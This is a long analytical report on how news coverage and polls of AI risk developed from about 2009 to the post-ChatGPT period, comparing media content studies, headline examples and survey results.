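Many editors referred to *The Terminator* instead. The film's robot illustrated the BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, and its name appeared in the headlines of Metro's *Will robots wipe out mankind like Terminators?* (2012) and SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012). Nerlich notes that some tabloids called the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk the centre for Terminator studies. Its founders had wider interests. Coghlan (2012), in *Mega-risks that could drive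 us to extinction*, listed nuclear war, engineered plagues and climate change alongside robots that escape human control.

The BBC article doesn't contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI". In Hui's report, Price's prediction about intelligence escaping "the constraints of biology" begins "In the case of artificial intelligence", but the BBC's version omits that phrase. A search for "artificial intelligence" would therefore find Hui's report but miss the BBC article.

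### Barrat, Bostrom, Hawking and Musk

James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, published *Our Final Invention* in October 2013. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed the book in the New Yorker that month, in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat to Humans?* (2013). According to Marcus, Barrat borrowed his main argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The argument is that a sufficiently intelligent machine with almost any goal will try to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal, so a robot built to play chess might try to build a spaceship.

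Marcus thought this was hasty, since chess computers such as Deep Blue had never tried to acquire resources. But he added that machines' goals might change once they could reprogram themselves, and concluded that Barrat was right to ask about the risk. Miller went further in *Artificial intelligence* (2013), published in the Washington Post that December, calling the book indispensable and asking President Obama to set up a commission on AI.

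On 1 May 2014, while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, the Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, by the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They compared people's response to AI to hearing that aliens would arrive in a few decades and replying only that we'd leave the lights on.

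Another version had already appeared in April in the Huffington Post as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*. In the passage Wei quoted that month in *We should take Skynet seriously*, the aliens send a "text message" rather than the Independent's "message". Because of small changes like this, software that removes only exact copies would count the two versions as separate warnings.

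*Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, came out that summer. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) describes it as a study of the future of AI and the risks it may pose to civilisation. The book was difficult, but it became a New York Times best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. A post on the community site MetaFilter, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), collected coverage from Reason, the Chronicle of Higher Education and Slate, which told readers in its headline that they should be "terrified".

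In August, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon" and that governments should start regulating it, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*. On 2 December, the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quoted Hawking as saying that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

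Journalists also quoted people who disagreed. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC he believed people would remain in charge of the technology for "a decently long time". The investor Roger McNamee told CNBC that worrying about AI was irrelevant when there were more immediate problems, such as pollution and government surveillance.

### Weapons, jobs and trading

Warnings about weapons came mostly from human rights campaigners. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. It came out less than a week before the first headlines about the Cambridge centre, so two unrelated announcements would make a monthly count of AI warnings jump that November. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013. That spring, the United Nations investigator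 Christof Heyns asked governments to declare moratoriums on such weapons.

The campaigners' main terms were "fully autonomous weapons" and "killer robots", and Heyns wrote of "lethal autonomous robotics". A search limited to "artificial intelligence" could easily miss these warnings, although Hawking and his co-authors treated the same weapons as a near-term danger of AI. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots website summarises and quotes the Huffington Post version of their article.

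Economists and engineers warned about AI's effect on work. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT argued in *Race Against the Machine* (2011) that digital technology was advancing faster than many workers could adapt, though they expected it to make society richer overall. In September 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of "computerisation". They and other researchers had judged 70 occupations by hand, and a program then used those judgements to rate all 702 occupations. Readers can easily mistake this estimate of what machines might become able to do for a forecast of unemployment.

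Both works discuss AI, but their titles refer to "the machine" and "computerisation". Fast and Horvitz's filter would miss a news report that used only those words.

The clearest case of automated trading going wrong came on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. American regulators later traced the start of the crash to one very large automated sale in a nervous market. The selling program based its sales on trading volume, not price, so it kept selling as prices fell. Regulators called it an algorithm, but it was simple, and a codebook that required a machine to show judgement or learning would probably leave the crash out. Hawking and his co-authors meant a different danger when they imagined AI "outsmarting financial markets" in 2014, because their concern was a machine that was too good at trading.

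### Was there a year without warnings?

The table places the main examples by year and type of harm.

| Year | Loss of control or extinction | Weapons | Jobs | Automated trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Markoff's story on the AAAI panel | Same story | Same story | – |
| 2010 | – | – | – | The May crash |
| 2011 | Tallinn in Copenhagen, on a blog | – | *Race Against the Machine* | – |
| 2012 | Bostrom in The Atlantic; the Cambridge centre | *Losing Humanity* | – | – |
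| 2013 | Price, Barrat, Marcus, Miller | The campaign; Heyns; Miller | Frey and Osborne; Marcus | – |
| 2014 | Hawking, Bostrom, Musk | Hawking and co-authors | Hawking and co-authors; BBC | Hawking and co-authors, in passing |

These examples include warnings about loss of control in every year except 2010, but the 2011 warning appeared on a blog. In the general press, there is a 32-month gap from July 2009 to March 2012. The longest gap between examples is 40 months for weapons and 27 months for jobs. Warnings about control and jobs were therefore continuous if a "long gap" means three years, but warnings about weapons were not. If a single calendar year without a warning counts as a long gap, none of the three kinds of warning was continuous.

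The blanks are weak evidence that no warnings appeared, because the examples come from well-known documents and a systematic newspaper search would probably fill several of them. Blanks are also likely by chance. If warnings of one type appeared at random once a year on average, a given year would have a 37% chance of containing none, and a six-year period would have a 94% chance of including at least one blank year. The New York Times also printed more articles of both kinds, pessimistic and optimistic, about AI after 2009, which makes a true absence of warnings in 2010 and 2011 less likely.

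Evidence that later warnings drew on earlier ones is much stronger. Markoff in 2009, Price in 2013 and the Independent article in 2014 all credited I. J. Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion. Moss (2014) noted that three of the four people who signed the Independent article sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. Miller cited Tallinn, Rees and their centre, and Musk recommended Barrat's book and Bostrom's. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced that long-term project to the 2009 panel's study.

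These links support the claim of continuity, but they also mean the warnings were not independent. Ten articles about the Cambridge centre are evidence that ten editors found it newsworthy, but they add little to the evidence that its three founders were worried.

Some warnings became stronger as journalists repeated them. Price wrote that Tallinn had rated death from AI as likely as death from heart disease or cancer, but added that Tallinn was "not always that pessimistic". Eleven months later, Miller wrote in his column that Tallinn thought AI *more* likely to kill him, and left out the qualification. Musk made his best-known remark in answer to a question from the audience. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he began "If I were to guess" and said that the biggest existential threat was "probably" AI. By December, the BBC was reporting, without those hedges, that he had warned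 that AI was "our biggest existential threat". Researchers who scored how extreme each warning was could mistake this editing for growing alarm.

### Was 2014 a turning point?

The arguments barely changed in 2014. Hawking told the BBC that an advanced AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", which is Good's idea from 1965. The near-term warnings in the Independent article came from the weapons campaigners and Brynjolfsson and McAfee. Musk's call for regulation was fairly new in this press coverage, though Miller had asked for a presidential commission ten months earlier.

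Hawking and Musk were much more famous than the people who had given the earlier warnings. The AAAI panelists were well known mainly to other computer scientists, and the Cambridge founders were a philosopher, an astronomer and a software entrepreneur. Hawking's and Musk's answers to a single question became international news. The Christian Science Monitor introduced its article by saying that when someone like Musk worries about AI, "the world listens". In May 2015, *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015) named Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates as the people raising the alarm, none of whom had appeared in Markoff's 2009 story.

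Opinion within the field may have changed as well. In his slides, Selman describes a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers in the five years after the panel, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. He gives no figures, and he had become more concerned himself. But Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, signed the Independent article, so by 2014 the warnings no longer came only from outside the field.

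Press attention probably rose in 2014 too. The best-seller and the two celebrities are good reasons to expect this, but a yearly count of articles would be better evidence, and the coverage in 2009 and November 2012 shows that earlier warnings also drew attention. Most likely, famous people brought an existing argument to a larger audience.

Musk is also the best example from these years for the view that people with money in AI spread the fear. He told CNBC in June 2014 that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on developments. But he was passing on arguments from a philosopher and a filmmaker, and calling for regulation is an unlikely way to promote an investment.

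### How far the concern had spread

Writers who took the danger seriously in 2013 did not think the public shared their worry. Marcus wrote that most people saw it as "silly science-fiction drivel", and Miller wanted to take the conversation beyond "a few hundred technology sector insiders". Scientific American's reviewer of Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, who knew Barrat personally, thought the argument had mostly stayed within science fiction and "a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts". Kirkus Reviews (2013) called those who were alarmed a minority, "perhaps growing in numbers". In *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, a LessWrong member was pleased to see Price in the Times but complained that the readers' comments "all miss the point".

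This seems to contradict the AAAI panelists who saw public concern growing in 2009, but the number of worried people can grow while they remain a small minority. People who campaign on a danger also have a reason to describe everyone else as complacent, while experts who receive worried letters may overestimate how many people are worried. Major newspapers and broadcasters reported warnings about AI years before ChatGPT. Their reports are not evidence that most readers believed the warnings, which polls are better able to measure.

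### Memories and lists made afterwards

Katja Grace's chronology fits these documents well. She recalls twenty or so worried people in the South Bay in 2009 and describes a community that was growing by 2012. She spent a few months with the group in 2009 and argued with them, because she was not yet convinced. The difference between her twenty and Miller's few hundred does not show that the number of worried people had grown more than tenfold by 2013, because Grace was counting people in one part of California and Miller was guessing at the size of a whole debate.

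Her account covers her own life, so it leaves out the AAAI panel, the campaign against autonomous weapons and the Oxford estimate of jobs at risk. Anyone who relied on it alone would think fewer kinds of people were worried than really were.

People also tend to date events by the famous ones they remember. A machine-learning researcher who entered the field in this period remembers the article by Hawking and his co-authors as the first loud attempt to alert the public, but the Cambridge centre had been in the headlines 17 months earlier. The same researcher had once implied that Russell began speaking out after *Superintelligence* appeared, then checked a list of Russell's talks and found that Russell had started in 2013. The book was more memorable, so it was easy to assume it came first.

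Lists compiled later have similar gaps. *Timeline of AI safety* has no entry dated 2012 and none for the AAAI panel or the Independent article. Its compilers try to include the launch of every AI safety organisation but are more selective about commentary after 2000. The Cambridge centre is therefore listed at its launch in July 2013, eight months after the headlines, and the only entries for 2010 are the foundings of two AI companies. These gaps mostly reflect what the compilers chose to include, rather than a quiet period in the press.

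Personal collections are even less suitable for counting. *AI Reading Archive* contains the articles about AI that one reader saved from March 2014 onwards. The first, and the only one from 2014, has the headline "Artificial Intelligence could kill us all". There are 29 articles from 2016, one from 2017, 46 from 2018 and none from 2019. The gap in 2019 doesn't mean that the press stopped writing about AI, since the compiler says the collection "wasn't curated systematically".

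## Press coverage from 2015 to the launch of ChatGPT

Several research teams have counted articles about AI published after 2014, so the record of this period relies less on famous examples. Newspapers were writing far more about AI well before ChatGPT, but researchers disagree about whether they also became more critical of it.

### The boom before ChatGPT

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five newspapers for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to mid-September 2018 and read 399 of the articles. They sampled each year in proportion to its number of articles, so the sample also shows how fast coverage grew. The sample contains 16 articles from 2009 to 2011 and 332 from 2016 to 2018. Allowing for the incomplete last year, the number of articles per year rose roughly 23-fold between the two periods.

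Most of the articles Chuan and colleagues found came from the New York Times, which Fast and Horvitz also studied. Fast and Horvitz found that AI's share of the newspaper rose only fourfold between 2009 and 2016, while Chuan and colleagues' sample grew from four articles to 67. Four articles are too few for a reliable baseline. The search terms probably also contribute to the difference, since Fast and Horvitz included paragraphs about robots, while Chuan and colleagues counted a single phrase that was becoming popular.

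Crépel and Cardon measured a smaller rise of 163%, or about 2.6-fold, from 2015 to 2019 in their 47 American and British sources. Their query included "algorithm", which was presumably already common in 2015, so their count started from a higher base.

The boom in AI coverage ended before ChatGPT launched. In the four outlets that Nguyen and Hekman studied, the yearly number of AI articles nearly quadrupled from 2010 to 2015, peaked in 2018 and then fell. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal that ProQuest lists with AI as a main subject. Coverage in these newspapers was minimal from 2010 to 2015, rose from about 2016, peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023. In the early 2020s, a few commentators thought another AI winter might be starting.

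### What the critical articles were about

Crépel and Cardon classified 2,091 articles as critical, an average of 7.1% of their corpus, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. They call this share fairly stable, but the standard deviation is large relative to the average. If it was calculated from five yearly figures, a steady rise from 4.0% to 10.2% would produce it. They also write that the rate of critical articles increased along with the volume, which is hard to reconcile with a stable share.

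The number of critical articles must have grown whether or not their share of AI coverage did. It rose about 2.6-fold, like AI coverage as a whole, if the share was flat, and nearly sevenfold if the share climbed from 4.0% to 10.2%.

The table shows the five largest themes, which together make up about three-quarters of the critical articles. The article counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

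| Theme | Share of critical articles | Articles | Example of a headline's subject | Trend, 2015 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web algorithms | 22% | 460 | Facebook accused of censoring conservatives | Fairly steady |
| Future of AI | 18% | 380 | AI creating a "useless class" of people | Fairly steady |
| Job automation | 14% | 290 | Robots threatening nearly a third of British jobs | High in 2017 and 2018, lower in 2019 |
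| Killer robots | 11% | 230 | Scientists calling for a ban | High in 2017 and 2018, lower in 2019 |
| Facial recognition | 10% | 210 | China monitoring Uighur Muslims | Sharp rise in 2019 |

Warnings about loss of control and extinction fall mostly under the "future of AI" theme. In April 2016, for example, the Express website ran the headline "End of Humanity?" above a story about an expert who thought AI could destroy us within decades. The theme accounts for only about 1.3% of all the AI articles, even though it also includes articles about machines that merely surpass people. The 47 sources published an average of about eight articles each on this theme in five years.

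Because the trend for this theme was steady, its share of AI coverage probably fell. If the yearly number of such headlines stayed level from 2015 to 2019 while AI coverage grew 2.6-fold, their share dropped by about 60%.

Criticism of a technology seems to have arrived with general interest in it. Crépel and Cardon counted terms such as "deepfake", "facial recognition" and "sex robots" in the articles they had not classified as critical, and found that these terms rose and fell in roughly the same years as the criticism. They suggest that journalists lost interest in some subjects, such as driverless cars, when the technology fell short of what its promoters had announced.

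Most coverage expressed no alarm about AI. The Reuters Institute found in 2018 that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources journalists cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The Reuters Institute also cites a review of 30 studies, in which Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues concluded that most research had found largely positive coverage.

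### Why some studies found a more critical press

Nguyen and Hekman and Chuan and colleagues both concluded that coverage had become more critical. The table compares their studies with Crépel and Cardon's.

| | Crépel and Cardon | Nguyen and Hekman | Chuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 47 general news sources | Two newspapers, two technology sites | Five American newspapers |
| Years | 2015–2019 | 2010–2021 | 2009–2018 |
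| Text judged | Headline | Whole article | Whole article |
| What counted | Criticism of a computing system | Words for four data risks | Any risk, including AI's shortcomings |
| Share of AI articles | 7.1% | 54.9% | 47.6% |
| Reported change | Fairly stable | More risks, more critical tone | More ethics and threats in 2018 |

The unit of analysis explains much of the gap between 7.1% and the other two figures. Nguyen and Hekman would count an article that praises a medical program and mentions patients' privacy near the end, but Crépel and Cardon would not. Such remarks could become more common for years without affecting the headlines, so both findings about the trend could be right.

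The findings also depend on how each study defined risk. Nguyen and Hekman found that 30% of all articles mentioned biased data, 24% surveillance, 20% cybercrime or cyberwar, and 9% false information. Their dictionary leaves out extinction and unemployment, so the rise in risk references can't show whether fear of either increased. Chuan and colleagues found that the technology's shortcomings were the most common risk, followed by job losses and privacy. Articles that mentioned a threat to human existence tended to be vague about it.

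Some of the change came from journalists covering different subjects. Nguyen and Hekman found two articles about governing AI in 2012 and 84 in 2019. About 69% of articles on this subject mentioned biased data, compared with 26% of other articles. If governance had grown from 2% to 20% of AI coverage, the share of all articles mentioning bias would have risen from about 27% to 35%, even if articles on each subject were no more critical than before. Articles also became longer, which made them more likely to include a risk word.

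The mix of outlets could also affect the trend. The average tone was most negative in the New York Times (−0.15) and most positive on the technology site Gizmodo (0.32). This difference is less than half of the typical variation between articles in the same outlet, so it would affect the trend only if the outlets' shares of the corpus changed a lot. Crépel and Cardon's sources include tabloids, but Nguyen and Hekman's do not.

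The studies also cover different years. In 2010, AI was mainly a research topic or a theme in fiction, so part of the growth in risk references may have happened before Crépel and Cardon's data begin. The growth may also have reversed. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites a later study by Nguyen in which 47% of articles centred on AI mentioned risks, but mentions of risks had decreased by 2020 and 2021.

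Chuan and colleagues found the clearest yearly change in these studies. Ethics came up in about 10 of the 123 articles they read from 2017 (8.1%) and 38 of the 142 from 2018 (26.8%). The 95% interval for the increase is about 10 to 27 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Discussion of threats from AI also peaked in 2018. But most of the articles that raised ethical questions did so only in general terms, and one even described using AI against the illegal wildlife trade.

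The figures for 2009 to 2014 are much less reliable because the sample has only 43 articles from those years. Only four are from 2009, so a single article would change that year's share by 25 percentage points. The sample can't show whether the press was less critical in 2009 than in 2015.

### Swedish opinion pages

Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion articles published from January 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 that mentioned AI, 74 of which were really about it. Three coders divided these among themselves and recorded whether each one's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Long-term risks included hypothetical dangers and threats to humanity's existence.

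Thirty-one articles were classified as being about short-term risks, 11 as being about long-term risks and 32 as having no core argument about risk. The number of articles rose markedly from January 2023, mostly because more of them covered short-term risks such as biased or unreliable systems. Articles about long-term risks increased more modestly.

These results give little support to the idea that companies supplied the most extreme warnings. Academics alone wrote eight of the 11 long-term articles, and people from industry alone wrote one. One article accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. However, the sample is so small that one author can greatly affect the results, and a single mathematician wrote four of the 11. Computer scientists wrote more articles overall than any other academic group, but none of the long-term ones.

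### The year before ChatGPT

For their closer analysis, Vicsek and colleagues chose July 2021 to June 2022, the last full year before the boom in generative AI. They found 208 articles that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph: 100 in the Wall Street Journal, 60 in the New York Times and 48 in the Washington Post.

Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46% of the articles, and the reverse was true in 37%. Drawbacks outweighed benefits in half of the Washington Post's articles, 43% of the New York Times's and 27% of the Wall Street Journal's. The most common drawback was AI's shortcomings, which 53% of the articles mentioned. About a quarter mentioned bias or inequality, and a fifth mentioned surveillance or privacy.

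The older fears had almost disappeared. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. In a rare example, a Washington Post columnist wrote in 2022 that we might have "spawned something we cannot govern". People who remember little talk of AI doom just before ChatGPT are right about these papers, but that year was unusually quiet, after several years in which job losses and killer robots had made headlines.

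The study also found that benefits dominated in 71% of the 52 articles where every cited source had a stake in the AI product under discussion, while drawbacks dominated in 21%. In the 41 articles where no source had such a stake, benefits dominated in 12% and drawbacks in 71%. Companies and developers with something to sell seem to have brought optimism into the news that year, while former employees, politicians and activists appeared in more critical articles. Journalists may also have chosen their sources to fit the story. Either way, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the claim that the industry was already using fear to advertise itself.

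### The jump after November 2022

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They used Google to collect 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. They left out sites that required a subscription, such as the New York Times.

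The paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly average in its results rose from 132 articles to 842, or about 6.4-fold. These averages match the total number of articles, so 6.4 is the better figure for the whole period. The tenfold figure may describe the months when coverage was highest.

Even 6.4 may be too high. One of the three search terms was "ChatGPT", which would find almost no articles from before the launch, and Google may favour recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, which seems low for a large news site. The abstract also describes coverage before the launch as historically high, but Vicsek and colleagues found a dip in the papers they studied, which would make a later rise look larger than if it were measured from the earlier peak.

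To measure danger language, Ryazanov and colleagues used a program that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or someone being at risk. They counted only labels related to danger in sentences that mentioned AI. The share of articles with at least one such label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. With the 6.4-fold rise in coverage, the number of articles with danger language rose about 7.6-fold, mostly because there were more articles about AI.

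Part of the rise in the share of articles containing danger language probably came from longer discussions of AI. The study's figures imply that articles averaged about 7.5 sentences mentioning AI before ChatGPT's launch and 8.6 after. If each sentence had the same independent chance of containing danger language, the extra sentences alone would have raised the share from 37.7% to about 42%. The density of danger language is a better measure because it doesn't depend on length. It rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% of all labels to 2.19%.

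However, danger language does not always describe a danger from AI, as in an article about software that detects fraud. Two of the researchers therefore read 200 sentences with danger labels from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the sentences from before the launch and 64% of those from after it. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Together with the rise in the density of danger language, this suggests that sentences presenting AI as dangerous became roughly two and a half times as common in text about AI.

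Much of the new alarm was about practical harms, such as cheating in exams and sophisticated email fraud. The share of sampled sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count. These could include fears of extinction, which the study doesn't count separately.

### Headlines in ten newspapers

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, compared the same two half-years in one national and one regional newspaper each from Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. They found 273 headlines about AI before the launch and 1,409 after, a 5.2-fold rise. Coverage grew every month, and the total for May 2023 was ten times that for November 2022. Their estimate is close to Ryazanov's, although the two studies share only one outlet, The Guardian, and collected articles in different ways. The size of the jump is therefore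 fairly well established.

The results on anxiety are harder to interpret. Negative feeling in the headlines increased 59%, although positive headlines remained more common. An index of "AI anxiety" rose 10.6% overall, but fell 6.8% in national papers and rose 61.4% in regional ones.

The index adds up nine features of a headline. One is whether it mentions dangers such as AI escaping human control or making people obsolete. Others include questions, pronouns, the future tense, simple wording and a lack of named people or places. A cheerful headline such as "Will AI plan your next holiday?" has several of these features, so the index partly measures clickbait. The features also don't occur together very consistently. Their reliability score is 0.587, below the minimum of 0.7 that researchers usually look for.

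The large rise in the regional papers' average anxiety score probably reflects a change in which papers published the headlines. Scores at four of the five papers rose by 16% to 59%, less than the combined 61.4%. Before the launch, the Spanish paper La Voz de Galicia, which had the lowest anxiety score, supplied 79 of roughly 100 regional headlines. Afterwards it supplied only about a third, because papers that had barely covered AI, such as the Manchester Evening News, began to write about it. The average would have risen even if every paper had kept the same style.

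### How much of the rise came before ChatGPT

Most of the growth in AI coverage came after the launch of ChatGPT, but the earlier growth was also large relative to the 2015 level. Suppose a newspaper published 100 AI articles in 2015, 200 in the year before the launch and 1,200 in the year after. Its coverage doubled before the launch, but that increase accounts for only 100 of the 1,100 added articles, or 9%.

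The starting year also matters. If the 23-fold rise in Chuan's sample is roughly right and the later slump halved coverage, there were still more than ten times as many articles when ChatGPT appeared as around 2010, a larger increase than the five- or sixfold jump at the launch. If the rise was fourfold, as Fast and Horvitz found, the earlier growth would be smaller than the jump at the launch.

There is less evidence on AI's share of all articles. The New York Times series ends in 2016, and the studies of the launch did not count all the articles the newspapers published. A newspaper's total output seldom changes much within a year, so AI's share of it probably also rose five- or sixfold. Shen's Wall Street Journal series on AI risk covers both periods, but its figures for 2016 and 2025 don't show how much of the rise came before the launch.

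The share of AI articles that warn of danger grew the least consistently before November 2022. Depending on the measure, it may have been level or rising until 2018, after which mentions of data risks declined. The clearest increase came with ChatGPT. Fears of losing control are a partial exception, since Fast and Horvitz found that the share of AI articles expressing them more than tripled between the 1980s and 2016.

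None of these studies counts articles about AI's dangers by one rule from 2015 to 2023. Vicsek's yearly counts cover the whole period but include all AI articles, whether or not they warn of danger. *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, by Xian and colleagues, covers January 2018 to November 2023 but only includes articles on generative AI, which newspapers rarely discussed in the early years. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023, which found that all three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts. The study examines how journalists tell the story of AI and doesn't measure how often they warn about it. Applying Ryazanov's danger labels to Crépel and Cardon's 47 sources for every year from 2015 to 2023 would fill most of the gap.

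## What surveys show about public worry

Press coverage is only a proxy for public concern. Editors choose which warnings to print, and many people never read an article about AI. If coverage and worry rise together, either may be causing the other, or both may result from the same events.

Fast and Horvitz tested whether fear of losing control of AI followed the same trend on Reddit as in the New York Times. They trained a classifier on the newspaper paragraphs that crowd workers had labelled for this fear, then ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". They counted a post only if the classifier gave it at least a 90% probability of expressing the fear. In a hand-checked sample of 100 posts, precision was 0.8. The share of posts expressing the fear changed over time in much the same way as the share of Times articles.

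This is some evidence that the trend was not peculiar to one newspaper, but Reddit users were younger, more often male and probably more interested in technology than the average American. The site also grew quickly in those years, so many of the later posts came from new users. Reddit users often link to news stories and argue about them, so some of the posts may echo the press. Fast and Horvitz don't report the classifier's recall, or its precision for individual years, so its errors could have changed over time.

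They also wrote that opinion polls showed "increasing existential fear", citing a British poll from 2015 and CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016). But they acknowledged that nobody had repeated these polls over time, which would be needed to show that fear was increasing.

### The questions that pollsters repeated

Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling programme, asked about robots in March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017. Interviewers visited about 27,000 people each time. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reports answers to several of the same questions from 26,415 people in spring 2024.

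In the United States, Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 adults in spring 2015, and Monmouth University (2023) asked 805 adults the same questions in late January 2023. One of the questions came from a 1987 survey by the company Cambridge Reports. Pew Research Center (2022) surveyed 10,260 members of its online panel in November 2021, and Pew Research Center (2026) lists the results of five later rounds. Chapman University regularly asks Americans how afraid they are of dozens of things, and *Chapman Survey of American Fears 2020/21 and 2022 Compared* (Chapman University, 2022) includes computers taking people's jobs.

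| Question | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Robots are good for society (Eurobarometer) | 76% (2012), 72% (2014), 68% (2017) | 63% (2024) |
| Robots steal people's jobs (Eurobarometer) | 70% (2012), 70% (2014), 72% (2017) | 66% (2024) |
| AI would do more harm than good (Cambridge Reports, then Monmouth) | 39% (1987), 42% (2015) | 41% (January 2023) |
| Worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence (Monmouth) | 44% (2015) | 55% (January 2023) |
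| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% (2021) | 38% (December 2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Afraid of computers replacing workers (Chapman) | 27.5% (2020/21), 27.6% (2022) | 46.8% (2024) and 49.2% (2025), with "AI" instead of "computers" |

Only four of these questions have at least two results from before ChatGPT, and only one of them, about robots, shows a clear rise in negative opinion. None of the four is about extinction or loss of control. The polls therefore can't confirm or refute the growth that Fast and Horvitz found in press warnings about losing control.

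### Europeans and robots

In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel analysed answers from 80,396 people in 27 countries to the first three Eurobarometer surveys. They combined answers to three questions into a score from 0 to 9: whether people had a positive or negative view of robots, whether robots were good for society, and whether robots were necessary for hard or dangerous jobs. The average score fell from 6.20 in 2012 to 6.01 in 2014 and 5.79 in 2017.

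This is a fairly small change, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person from 2017 would have a less favourable view than a random person from 2012 about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed.

Comfort with having a robot assist at work fell more sharply, from 5.09 to 4.17 on a scale from 0 to 9, and almost all of the drop came after 2014. But people became slightly more comfortable with the idea of a robot operating on them. Gnambs and Appel suggest that news reports about robots taking jobs may have made people warier of robots at work. They did not test this, and the share of people who thought robots steal jobs hardly changed over the same period.

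More experience with robots doesn't explain the decline either. According to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015), 82% of people who had used a robot viewed robots positively, compared with 60% of those who had not. Slightly more people had used one in 2014 than in 2012, yet the share with a positive view fell from 70% to 64%.

A change in wording may explain some of the later decline. Gnambs and Appel describe the questions as being about robots, but Innovators Magazine reports the 2017 results as covering both robots and artificial intelligence. The interviewers also gave a reassuring introduction, which defined a robot as a machine that helps people with everyday tasks and included cleaning and searching for disaster victims as examples. Answers to these questions provide little evidence about fear of a machine that escapes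 human control.

Europeans were less worried about robots and AI taking jobs in 2024 than in 2017, even though news coverage of AI had surged after ChatGPT's release. The share who expected robots and AI to destroy more jobs than they create fell by eight percentage points to 66%, with declines in 25 of the 27 countries. The share of Germans who agreed that robots and AI steal jobs fell by 18 points.

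### Fear for humanity's existence

Monmouth's question comes closest to existential risk. Interviewers asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023, and the share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%.

Both samples were small. With a rough adjustment for weighting, the 95% interval for the increase is about 3 to 19 points, so the increase is probably real but may be modest.

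Other kinds of pessimism hardly changed. In both years, nearly three-quarters of people expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy, and just over half expected them to hurt people's quality of life. Opinion on whether AI would do more good or harm had shifted earlier, between 1987 and 2015, mostly towards "equal amounts of harm and good", which rose from 29% to 43%. The share who expected more good than harm fell from 20% to 11%, while the share who expected more harm rose only from 39% to 42%.

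Monmouth finished interviews for the second poll on 30 January 2023. Most of the events in Nirit Weiss-Blatt's account of an AI panic that year came later, including the two open letters and the column about the Bing chatbot that she treats as the turning point. A majority of Americans already said they were worried about AI threatening human existence. But ChatGPT had been out for two months, and 60% of respondents had heard of products like it. The two polls can't show how much of the increase came in those two months and how much in the previous seven and a half years.

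Question order may also have contributed. In 2023, interviewers asked about ChatGPT, students cheating and a possible federal AI regulator before they asked about AI's threat to human existence. None of the preceding questions was in the 2015 poll, and suggesting that AI might need a regulator could make it sound more dangerous.

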